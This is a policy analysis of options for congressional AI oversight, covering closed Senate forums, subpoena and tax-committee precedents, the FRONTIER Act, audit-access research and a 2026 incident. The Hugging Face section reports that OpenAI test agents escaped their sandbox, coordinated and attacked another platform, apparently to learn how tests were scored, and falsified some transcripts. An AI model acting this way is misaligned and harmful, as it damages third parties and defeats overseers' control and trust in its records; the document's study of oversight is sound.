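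The task force set out several ways Congress could override state AI laws, but recommended commissioning a study first. Some Republicans instead spent much of 2025 trying to temporarily bar states from regulating AI. They could not find enough votes, according to Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy*, and the White House then signalled that it would act by executive order. The task force's members had no formal role in the dispute.

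Congress did act on deepfakes, which the task force had called a growing harm. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. But senators had introduced the bill six months before the task force reported, so its passage is weak evidence of the task force's influence.

These few cases suggest that the report's ideas advanced when the executive already liked them or when a member with another position took them up, but they do not prove that the House ignored the report. Obernolte thought many of its recommendations matched the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, and some officials may well have read the report. He could pursue two of its ideas because he went on to lead a subcommittee of the House science committee. A standing AI committee could have drafted the bills itself and reported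 them to the House, though many bills from standing committees also never reach a vote.

Cooperation between the parties did not last either. In December 2025 House Democrats formed their own Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, to meet throughout 2026. Lieu was one of three co-chairs, and Democrats from the old task force were to have "key roles". Two more co-chairs, Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone, were the senior Democrats on the science and commerce committees, so the commission had a link to committees that write House bills. Lofgren complained that Republicans were "largely MIA" on AI policy. A party's commission can prepare an agenda for its own members, but it can't issue subpoenas and has no right to information from the executive. Officials and companies may also see little reason to confide in a one-party body.

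In 2025, Ireland's parliament created a joint committee on AI with members from both chambers. The committee is somewhat more durable than one set up to prepare a single report, because it can work for the whole parliamentary term. It still ends when the lower house dissolves, so the next parliament will have to decide whether to set it up again.

### Finland's permanent committee

Finland's parliament created its Committee for the Future in 1993 to consider a government report on the country's long-term prospects, and made it permanent in 2000. It has 17 members, all legislators. The Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future* describes the committee as a think tank for policy on the future, science and technology.

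Most parliamentary committees follow one ministry, but this one's counterpart is the prime minister. At least once in each parliamentary term, the prime minister's office sends parliament a report on long-term questions, and the committee prepares parliament's reply. This guarantees members a discussion with the prime minister before policies are settled. The committee also advises other committees on budgets and government reports, but it spends most of its effort on projects it chooses itself, and it regards this freedom as one of its main strengths.

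AI has been one of those projects. The Committee for the Future's *AI solutions now and in the future* (2022) includes the record of a meeting at which members questioned two characters that an outside specialist had created with GPT-3, an early large language model. The report came out in March, eight months before ChatGPT made such conversations common. The exchange was partly a stunt, but legislators who had tried the technology were probably better placed than most to judge the excitement that followed.

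The committee's technology studies also build on one another. In 2014 it published a survey of 100 possible technological breakthroughs, using a method called the Radical Technology Inquirer, and in 2016 it examined how those technologies had developed since. The Committee for the Future's *Humanoid robots from now to 2040’s* (2025) used a version of the same method, with AI doing much of the analysis, to study the effects of humanoid robots up to the 2040s. The report is 272 pages long because the committee wanted readers to be able to check how reliable the AI-assisted method was. Revisiting old forecasts and testing new methods is slow work that a task force with a ten-month term is unlikely to attempt.

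The committee is much weaker as an overseer. It does not normally handle bills. Finland's constitution gives every parliamentary committee a right to information from the government on matters within its remit, but this right does not cover the records of a foreign AI developer. The committee's focus on the long term may also distract it from awkward questions about current models. Its modest powers have probably helped it survive, since no minister or rival committee has much to gain from abolishing it. The atomic energy committee in the US Congress, by contrast, made enemies by using its far greater powers.

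### The Senate's closed forums

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic majority leader, decided that ordinary hearings would not work for AI. Hearings centre on senators' questions, but he wanted leading specialists to talk to one another "while senators and our staffs and others just listen", VentureBeat reported. He and three colleagues, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. They arranged three briefings for senators that summer, one classified, and then nine closed "AI Insight Forums" between September and December.

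The working group was not a committee, had no powers, and did not seek to replace the Senate's committees. In *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, Schumer told the guests that senators would listen, learn and then "rely on our committees to lead the way".

More than 60 senators attended the first forum on 13 September, along with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and other executives. The senators could not question the guests. "All of the senators are sitting there, and ask no questions," Elizabeth Warren told reporters, according to Axios (2023). She had also objected before the forum, saying in the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* that billionaires who wanted to lobby Congress for favourable rules could do it in public. The Republican Josh Hawley was equally suspicious of the executives'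 motives.

The forums were meant to educate the whole Senate, but senators' attendance soon fell. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) compiles what participants disclosed about each session and lists the senators who came. Only two senators joined the four hosts for any part of the eighth forum, on the most serious risks from AI, and five joined them for the ninth, on national security. Many aides attended, so senators' offices may have learned from the forums even when the senators themselves were absent.

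The guest list became more varied over the same period. About 60 percent of the guests at the first forum came from prominent technology companies. Later sessions included more academics, trade unionists and civil rights groups, though only three of the 21 guests at the national security forum represented civil liberties groups or workers. Time was short throughout. The fourth forum gave 16 people two hours to cover subjects that included hiring, health care and banking. At the eighth, Schumer asked each guest to estimate, in 30 seconds or less, the probability of an AI catastrophe.

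The working group published its roadmap in May 2024. It called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on civilian AI and left most regulatory questions to the committees. It also encouraged the executive branch to tell Congress about its AI activities "in a timely fashion". The working group could only request this information, which the intelligence committees have a legal right to receive.

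*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected reactions to the roadmap. IBM's chief executive praised it, but civil society groups mostly disliked it. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the research group AI Now, called the forums a "stalling tactic" that had diverted the momentum for regulation into a private process dominated by industry. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and a guest at one of the forums, thought they could have brought together many perspectives but that the roadmap had wasted the opportunity.

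### The argument over closed doors

The dispute returned after Democrats won the Senate in the November 2026 midterm elections and began debating who should lead them. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) urged the next leader not to repeat Schumer's closed meetings. Both work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit that had asked Schumer in June 2023 to open the meetings and publish their materials.

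Hickok and Rotenberg argue that the forums gave technology executives "extraordinary access" to senators, while the press and public could neither watch the sessions nor test the executives' claims. The Senate never released a comprehensive record. The resulting roadmap emphasised funding, included little on safeguards and mentioned data centres once. They also think the secrecy contributed to the failure of bills on deceptive election material, high-risk systems and personal data, because public hearings would have helped voters understand the proposals and the need to act. In their view, the harm has grown since then because voters now care much more about the subject. They cite an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress.

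The complaint about the record is largely right, though a partial record exists. The roadmap's appendix links to the guests' written statements, and the Office of Chuck Schumer's *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists statements even for the session on national security. But the public can't read the discussion. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the eighth forum, told Miller that the guests who put the probability of catastrophe at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. That would be useful for voters to know, but without a transcript nobody outside the room can check it or see how those guests defended their answers.

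The point about privileged access applies to the guest list as much as to the closed doors, since senators could also fill a televised hearing with chief executives. But privacy makes an unbalanced list easier to get away with, because critics who were not invited cannot answer claims they never hear. It also hides how speaking time is divided. Several people at the fourth forum told Miller that the head of Clearview AI, a controversial facial recognition company, had spoken a great deal, partly because guests could talk more freely than at a hearing.

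The claim about failed bills is weaker. In the week of the first forum alone, two Senate subcommittees and the full Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee held hearings on AI, so the public had plenty of chances to hear about the subject. Bills also often fail after open hearings. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations, and the House task force, whose members asked the public for comments, had achieved little more a year later. Secrecy may have contributed, but party disagreement and divided jurisdiction would have been serious obstacles anyway.

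Supporters of the forums thought privacy improved the conversation. In *2023's most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023), Mike Capps, the head of an AI company and a guest at the seventh forum, said that the senators were well informed and that nobody was trying to produce a partisan moment for television. He saw disagreements among the guests but not among the senators. Young, one of the hosts, was surprised at how little his colleagues disagreed about the government's role. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator who had expected very little from the first forum, said she had learned a lot.

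This is believable, given how chief executives answer questions in five-minute rounds. But most of the praise came from hosts and guests, who had reason to think well of the event. Agreement is also easier in private, when nobody has to vote or defend a position to constituents. The main benefit of a private meeting is that senators can admit ignorance and ask basic questions without embarrassment, but the first forum did not allow them to ask any questions.

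### Which parts of AI oversight need secrecy

The forums discussed very little that was secret. Copyright, elections, privacy and jobs are ordinary political subjects, and senators had held their classified briefing separately. Schumer closed the forums to encourage candour, a reason that could apply to almost any meeting.

A Senate committee can close a meeting only if a majority votes in public to do so, for a reason listed in the Senate's rules, such as protecting national security or trade secrets. Having a better conversation is not a listed reason. The requirement did not apply to the forums because they were not committee meetings. Giving a permanent committee responsibility for AI would therefore make it harder to hold closed sessions without a stated justification, which Hickok and Rotenberg should welcome.

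An AI committee would still need closed sessions to discuss some subjects, such as intelligence about another country's AI, instructions for getting past a model's safeguards, or an unpatched flaw that a model has found in widely used software. Publishing such details could cause the harm the committee is trying to prevent. Developers also have a fair claim to protect their model weights and training methods from competitors. Employees who report a danger may need the committee to hide their names, especially if only a few people could have known what they reported.

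In each of these cases, only part of the subject needs to be secret. A committee could disclose that a model had helped testers with a dangerous task and how the developer responded, while withholding the task and the method. It can also usually describe a software flaw once engineers have repaired it, and a test result that was sensitive before a model's release may be harmless a year later. A company that wants information withheld should therefore have to say what damage publication would do and for how long, much as Britain's intelligence agencies must when they ask their oversight committee for deletions. Neither embarrassment nor a general preference for keeping test results private would count as damage.

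The debate over what the law should require belongs in public. If a developer opposes licensing or wants limits on its liability, voters can judge that position only if they hear it and the replies of people who disagree. Companies should also explain in public how they generally decide that a model is safe. A senator might get a franker account in private, but the committee can later hold the company to the public one.

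Private conversations can still help with preparation. Hickok and Rotenberg point to the 9/11 Commission, which held public hearings on a matter of national security. It also interviewed more than 1,200 people, mostly in private, and met President Bush and Vice President Cheney together behind closed doors. The commission used the interviews to learn what had happened and the hearings to present the important parts to the public. An AI committee's staff could likewise interview engineers privately first, when basic or clumsy questions do no harm, and the committee could then call executives to testify publicly about what the staff had found.

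For the sessions it did close, the committee could publish the date, the subject, its reason for closing them and the names of everyone who attended, except names that would expose a source. It should also keep a full transcript and set a date for reviewing whether to release it. Even an unreleased transcript is useful, because later members and staff can compare what a company told their predecessors with what it did afterwards. Senators who take office in January 2027 can read the statements that guests prepared for the 2023 forums, but not their replies when someone in the room disagreed.

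## Access to private companies' records: two congressional precedents and the AI developers

Congress has no standing right to see the records of the private companies that build most frontier AI. A committee that wants a developer's test results must usually ask for them or issue a subpoena. By contrast, the Joint Committee on Taxation can obtain confidential tax returns without a subpoena. When the Senate investigated the website Backpage, the company fought a subpoena for most of a year. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Members of Congress wrote to OpenAI about the break-in, but at first they learned little beyond what the company was already publishing.

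### Subpoenas to companies

The Supreme Court confirmed in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) that Congress can compel private citizens to give evidence. Mally Daugherty, an Ohio banker whose brother had been attorney general, had refused a summons from a Senate committee investigating the Justice Department. The Court ruled against him, reasoning that legislators cannot write good laws without information and that the people who hold it often won't volunteer it.

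An inquiry needs a legislative purpose, but the committee doesn't need a pending bill. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), the Supreme Court accepted that a proper inquiry may produce no result. It also ruled that judges cannot block a legitimate subpoena in advance, because the Constitution protects legislators from lawsuits over their official work. The Senate had subpoenaed a bank, and the organisation whose accounts it wanted could not stop the subpoena. An AI committee could likewise subpoena an auditor or contractor that held a developer's records.

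Contempt of Congress carries up to a year in jail. But the full chamber must vote to refer the case to a prosecutor, and even a conviction doesn't force the company to hand over the documents.

The Senate has a better way than the House to obtain companies' records. Under a 1978 law, it can vote to send its lawyers to the federal court in Washington for an order to comply with a subpoena. A judge can then penalise anyone who disobeys the order until they hand over the material. The law covers companies, but not executive officials who refuse on the government's behalf. The House has no equivalent statute. It can vote to sue under general federal law, but the other side may dispute whether the court can hear the case.

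Companies have no general right to keep trade secrets from Congress. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold commercial secrets from the public, but not from Congress. In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), an appeals court let the Federal Trade Commission give a House subcommittee an oil company's confidential figures on its gas reserves. The court saw no evidence that the legislators would necessarily publish the figures.

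Companies still have some reason to worry about leaks. The criminal law against revealing trade secrets applies mainly to executive officials, and the Constitution protects a member who reads a confidential document aloud at a hearing. The Senate can punish senators and aides who leak, but punishment would not undo the damage. Committees therefore often negotiate, and may agree to read the most sensitive pages without taking copies. An AI committee could also leave model weights out of its requests, since it could learn very little from them without a large computing facility and people to run it.

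### The Joint Committee on Taxation

The tax committee grew out of a dispute over secret tax settlements. In 1924 Senator James Couzens, a Michigan Republican who had made his fortune at the Ford Motor Company, began investigating the Bureau of Internal Revenue, now the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). His committee found that officials had privately settled large companies' tax bills under unpublished rules. The Treasury then claimed that Couzens owed more than $10 million on the sale of his Ford shares, but the Board of Tax Appeals later found that he had overpaid.

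Congress created the joint committee in 1926, partly to keep watch on the tax authorities after Couzens finished his investigation. It has ten members, five from each chamber's tax-writing committee, and each group of five has three from the majority and two from the minority. The members seldom meet, and the staff do most of the work.

These economists, lawyers and accountants serve both parties in both chambers. They estimate how much each tax bill would raise or cost, and Congress uses their figures as the official ones. The committee has probably lasted so long largely because Congress can hardly pass a tax bill without such an estimate, and neither party wants the other's economists to supply it. Busy chairs, by contrast, could manage without the Office of Technology Assessment's reports.

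Section 6103(f) of the tax code governs access to returns. It sets different conditions for different people in Congress:

- The chairs of the two tax-writing committees and the joint committee can request any return in writing, and the Treasury "shall furnish" it. If the return identifies a taxpayer, the committee must receive it in closed session unless the taxpayer consents to something else.
- The joint committee's chief of staff can also request any return, without waiting for a vote, and can pass it on to those three committees.
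- Other committees need a special resolution from their chamber before they can ask.
- Anyone with lawful access to returns can take them to one of the three tax committees if they believe the information may reveal misconduct or the abuse of a taxpayer.

A provision like the last one would give worried employees of AI developers a lawful place to take confidential records, so they would not have to choose between staying silent and going to the press.

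An official who wilfully discloses a tax return without authority commits a felony and can go to prison for up to five years. Looking at a return without authority is also a crime. AI developers might accept similar access to their records more readily if staff who leaked their secrets faced similar punishment.

The committee also reviews large refunds before the government pays them. Under section 6405, the IRS must report any refund above $2 million, or $5 million for most corporations, and then wait 30 days. The report includes the taxpayer's name, the amount and an explanation of the decision. The committee's staff can point out mistakes during the wait, though they can't veto the refund. Couzens, by contrast, had to investigate settlements years after officials had made them.

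This system depends on the executive's cooperation. In April 2019 the House Ways and Means Committee requested six years of President Trump's tax returns. It had a clear legal right to them, but the Treasury refused, and the committee received them only in November 2022, more than three years later, after the Supreme Court had declined to intervene. In December the committee voted along party lines to publish them. That vote would worry any company, because a majority can lawfully make confidential records public by reporting them to the full chamber.

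Copying the tax committee for AI would also mean newly requiring companies to file records with an agency, as taxpayers do with the IRS.

### The Backpage inquiry

Backpage was a classifieds site whose adult section carried advertisements for sex, some of which offered children. In 2015 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations asked how the company screened those advertisements. The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Rob Portman, and its senior Democrat, Claire McCaskill, worked together throughout the investigation.

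| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | The subcommittee issues its first subpoena, and Backpage refuses to comply |
| 1 October 2015 | The subcommittee replaces it with a narrower subpoena to Carl Ferrer, the chief executive |
| 19 November 2015 | Ferrer fails to appear at a hearing |
| 17 March 2016 | The Senate votes 96 to 0 to go to court |
| 5 August 2016 | A federal judge orders Ferrer to produce the documents |
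| 13 September 2016 | The Supreme Court refuses to delay the order |
| January 2017 | The subcommittee publishes its report |

Backpage argued that the First Amendment protected its decisions about what to publish. Judge Rosemary Collyer rejected this argument. The documents then showed why the company had resisted. It had deleted words suggesting that the person in an ad was a child, then published the rest of the ad. Backpage closed its adult section as the report came out.

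The second subpoena led to a court order after ten months and a report after fifteen, even though both parties supported enforcement and no senator voted for the company. An AI developer would probably have more support in Congress. But more than half of the ten months passed before the Senate voted to go to court, a step it had not taken to enforce a subpoena in over twenty years. A committee that expected resistance could shorten this delay by setting short deadlines and asking for a vote as soon as a company missed one.

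Delay matters less for an inquiry into a company's past behaviour, such as this one, than for an inquiry into a model still in use.

### What AI developers must disclose

Committees would need fewer subpoenas if developers already had to report to somebody. The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to its commerce and science committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow, Targeted News Service reported.

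The U.S. House of Representatives' July text, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They would have to report a "critical safety incident", such as losing control of a model, to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Malik and colleagues propose the same time limit for notices about autonomous cyber weapons.

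Larger companies would have more duties. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework, pay an outside auditor to check each year that it was following the framework, and send Commerce regular confidential summaries of the risks from models it used internally. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by Commerce, which would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough and report at least every six months.

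King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but points out gaps in these thresholds. The strictest checks apply only to companies that exceed both the revenue and spending thresholds, so a company that spent $10 billion before selling anything would escape them. Commerce could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation.

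The bill entitles auditors to access all the records, staff and systems they reasonably need, although a developer could make them work on its premises and restrict their notes. The verification organisations would have to describe any serious limit on their access in their reports. This rule is sensible because readers would know when a reassuring conclusion rests on partial evidence.

Congress would see much less. From 2028, Commerce would send it a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about incidents. The report would leave out trade secrets and anything that might harm security. The Government Accountability Office would report separately on the market for verification organisations. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that Congress would receive every emergency order suspending or restricting a model, along with twice-yearly reports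 on the use of that power.

State attorneys general could sign up to receive the incident reports. Iowa's attorney general could read a report that the chair of the Senate commerce committee would have to request from the Commerce Department. The committee could subpoena it, and the bill's exemption from freedom of information requests would not be a valid reason to refuse. But the bill requires Commerce to limit access to people with "a specific need to know", and an official might cite that limit to withhold the report. Congress could fix this fairly easily by naming the committees that must receive the reports.

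Other arrangements have the same gap. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The companies are acting under a voluntary accord they signed in September. A committee that wanted an auditor's findings would have to request or subpoena them.

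The European Commission has stronger legal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, The Next Web, August 2026). The AI Act also requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents to the Commission. But the European Parliament's working group on the Act has no power to demand the Commission's files on a company.

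| Arrangement | Who receives the developer's information | What a legislature receives automatically |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text, pending) | Commerce, auditors and state attorneys general who opt in | Anonymous yearly totals, and any emergency orders |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Auditors the companies hire | Nothing by law |
| EU AI Act (in force) | The European Commission | No developer's confidential file |

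### How much access auditors need

An auditor's report is useful to a committee only if the auditor can find the problems. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what helps auditors find them. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each one's access to a model's internal workings, the number of queries it could send the model, and its computing capacity.

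The results depended on the task. More questions and computing helped more than access to the model's internals when the task was to estimate whether the model treated two groups of people differently. But internal access was decisive for catching a developer that passed off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. For detecting lies by four large language models, some access to their internal activity was crucial, and deeper access added little. When the lies were of a kind the auditor had not encountered in training, deeper access did not always help, though more computing did.

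If a company refused to give access to a model's internals, a committee negotiating with it might for some purposes accept a much larger number of test questions instead, but not if it suspected the company of doctoring the results. The evidence is still preliminary, because the first two experiments used small models that the researchers had trained themselves. They also did not test access to logs or company documents, which investigators would need most after an accident.

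### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in July 2026 when some agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face over several days. On 16 July Hugging Face announced a break-in to its systems and said it suspected an AI agent (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). OpenAI acknowledged its role five days later. On 28 July it revealed that its models had also compromised accounts on other platforms, according to a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026).

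OpenAI invited outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour. Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

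The investigators had good access in some respects. They read over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, the second time to fill gaps they had pointed out. They took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

But OpenAI limited the investigation to seven agreed questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded earlier incidents, OpenAI's response and a later compromise of its infrastructure. Goyal and colleagues add that the investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, although METR said the report noted any omission that was important to its conclusions.

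METR also acknowledged that it needs good relations with AI companies and had worried that its report might discourage others from inviting investigators. It said these concerns had affected its judgement calls about drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. A committee with a legal right to the records would not need a company's invitation to investigate again.

OpenAI published its own account on 26 August, the same day as METR (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). By then, Republican Andy Ogles and Democrat Delia Ramirez had requested a briefing from OpenAI (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*). State attorneys general had sent a letter on 4 August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026), and Representative Greg Casar had asked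 for the agents' logs on 10 August.

OpenAI replied to Casar on 31 August, mostly by pointing to material that it and others had already published, and did not hand over the logs. Casar (2026) responded by listing what he still wanted to know, including how often OpenAI's models had gained unauthorised access to the internet, whether the company had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, and how it had classified the risk from these models before testing them.

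Senator Blumenthal (2026) raised another discovery on 9 September. Outside researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts, apparently by OpenAI's agents, on an abandoned German website. They suggested that OpenAI had known about this by June and had cut off the agents' access. He asked why the company had not disclosed the matter.

| Fact | Who held it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first got past OpenAI's internet controls on 26 May | OpenAI | By 2 September, in the reports Casar cites |
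| OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and testing continued | OpenAI | By 2 September, in the same reports |
| Somebody had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 16 July |
| OpenAI's agents were responsible | OpenAI | 21 July |
| The agents had compromised accounts elsewhere | OpenAI | 28 July |
| About 1,200 agents had communicated, and about 700 had joined the attack | OpenAI, then METR | 26 August |
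| Agents had apparently used a German website | Outside researchers, and possibly OpenAI | By 9 September |
| The complete logs and the number of earlier escapes | OpenAI | Still unpublished when Casar wrote on 2 September |

The most formal inquiry in Congress came from Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. He called it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour, and asked 16 questions (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). He also requested internal communications and technical records by 1 October (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). He did not issue a subpoena, and a company that wanted to resist could also have questioned the subcommittee's jurisdiction over AI testing.

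Senator Chris Van Hollen separately asked OpenAI to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess its models. The company answered both senators' inquiries by telling reporters that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records to the other side, but a judge may keep them confidential, and a settlement could end the case before anyone else reads them, so Congress would have to request the records itself.

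### Subpoena, notice or standing access

Subpoena power would not have helped a committee before the attack, because the committee had no reason to issue a subpoena. Afterwards, a committee with that power could have demanded the complete logs, the security alerts and the messages between managers who decided to continue testing. It would not have had to accept OpenAI's seven questions or its choice of dates.

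If OpenAI had cooperated, the records might have arrived within weeks. If a committee had subpoenaed OpenAI on 22 July and the company had resisted for as long as Backpage did, the court order would have come in late May 2027 and the report at the end of October. OpenAI published its own account in five weeks, so a contested subpoena would have been a much slower way to get the basic facts than waiting for that account.

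The records could also mislead a committee that lacked technical staff. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read the material and warned that these tools were often unreliable. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident, including how training contributed to it, could take weeks or months.

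A duty to notify might have alerted the committee earlier. If OpenAI had recognised the 26 May escape immediately and reported it within 72 hours, the notice would have arrived about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A notice after the 27 June alert would have arrived about eleven days before the attack. Either notice could have prompted the committee to phone OpenAI and ask what it had changed before the next test.

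This depends on how the law defines an incident. Goyal and colleagues say that even the July attack did not trigger a mandatory report under California's law, which covers only narrowly defined harms and risks. The FRONTIER Act's phrase "loss of control" would probably cover the attack, but the bill does not define the phrase, and a company might argue that a brief escape in May or an unexplained alert in June did not qualify. After the incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language on containing models to the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). A rule that required a report whenever a model left its authorised environment would leave less room for argument, but it would also produce more trivial reports to review.

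| Committee's access | Before the attack | After the attack | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena alone | Nothing, unless someone tipped it off | Complete records, in weeks or after a long court case | It must know that something has happened |
| Duty to notify the committee | Possibly the escape in May or the alert in June | Basic facts within days, but not the logs | The company decides whether an event counts |
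| Standing access | Any alerts and test records its staff thought to request | Logs and internal records without a new vote | Staff can miss the important file, and whoever holds it may refuse |

Standing access like the tax committee's would have been the most useful of the three, but only if staff used it regularly. A committee that waited for news before asking would only have gotten the records faster. A chief of staff who asked each month for a list of escapes and security alerts could have learned about the events of May and June without waiting for OpenAI to decide that they were serious. Staff could then have requested the logs for those dates, including the weeks that METR's investigation left out.

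Developers would object that this amounts to a permanent search of their private files. The tax precedent partly addresses this objection, since tax returns also contain business secrets, which the law protects with closed sessions and prison terms for leaks. Tax returns follow standard forms, but a company's logs could contain almost anything, including its customers' conversations. A law on AI would therefore need to list the records that developers must file, such as safety test results, security alerts and accounts of AI escapes, and exclude customers' data.

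The tax committee's review of refunds suggests a way to get staff to look at the right moment. Developers could file a short containment plan before each test of a model's hacking skills, then wait a few days while the staff read it. A thirty-day wait would be too long for a company that runs such tests constantly. The staff would have no veto, but they could have asked OpenAI in early July how its agents had reached the internet in May and what would stop them from doing it again.

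## The 2026 proposals for an AI committee in Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. By early December, five Democratic senators and the Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, had called for a committee on AI. Some wanted a Senate panel that would investigate and make recommendations, while others wanted a joint committee of both chambers. Most said little about what classified information the committee could see or who would work for it.

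AI was also an issue in the contest to lead the Senate's Democrats. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland entered the race against Chuck Schumer on 12 November. *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026) reports that a week later he called for mandatory safeguards on AI companies and for changes to congressional procedure to stop powerful companies from holding up bills indefinitely. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) cites a 23 November tally of 16 senators for Schumer, six for Van Hollen, three more who opposed Schumer without backing anyone else, and about 31 with no clear position. The result matters for an AI committee because the majority leader largely decides what the Senate debates.

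### Proposals for a Senate select committee

On 28 September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico asked Schumer and the Republican leader, John Thune, for a bipartisan select committee, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reports that he wanted a dedicated panel to coordinate AI policy. Eight Senate committees claim parts of the subject, so somebody probably should coordinate them. But a committee without legislative authority would have to persuade the other chairs to cooperate, as Schumer's working group tried to do in 2023.

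Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona gave more detail in his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, calling for a panel that would start work with the new Congress, have subpoena power and include both parties in its leadership. He was responding partly to a report that a researcher had left Anthropic and warned of an industry-wide rush to build AI systems that can improve themselves.

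Gallego's committee would hold hearings on national security and respond to AI's effects on workers and the economy. It would also study risks to children, consumers, privacy, civil rights, elections and infrastructure, as well as AI's demand for energy. This agenda is reasonable for a two-year study but too broad for a small staff to monitor closely. The committee would have to produce "actionable legislative recommendations", which suggests that other committees would still handle the bills. The House task force made 89 recommendations on similar terms, and nobody was assigned to follow them up. Gallego's committee could at least subpoena evidence that companies did not want to volunteer and base its recommendations on it.

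John Hickenlooper of Colorado raised the idea as a question for the two candidates for leader, Schumer and Van Hollen. In a letter on 19 November, he asked them for a "day-one plan" on AI that would support outside testing of models and hold companies accountable (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He also wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement.

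Hickenlooper suggested that the Senate consider a select committee with "the power and resources" to keep up with AI. It would "complement" existing committees, so he apparently did not intend to take much away from them. He did not say which powers it would have, how much money it would need or how long it would last.

In his letter, he also gave a partisan reason for the committee, which he thought would help in "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". This argument suited a leadership race among Democrats, but it is less likely to attract Republicans, whose cooperation the committee would need to continue its work after they next won the Senate. Gallego's insistence on shared leadership would give Republicans a better reason to take part.

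### Proposals for a joint committee

Van Hollen answered Hickenlooper with a letter proposing a bipartisan joint committee instead. He argued that AI concerns every standing committee in the Senate. He wanted the joint committee to hear from a range of experts and develop legislation that both parties could support. Giella describes the committee as one part of a plan that also included passing existing bipartisan bills and giving the current committees a stronger role in oversight.

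Van Hollen's plan went furthest on technical advice because he also wanted to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment. The office would serve all of Congress, so its analysts could help the joint committee without belonging to it, which would protect them somewhat if the committee fell out of favour. The committee would still need a few specialists of its own, since the old office produced studies and took no part in the daily work of questioning witnesses or reading company files.

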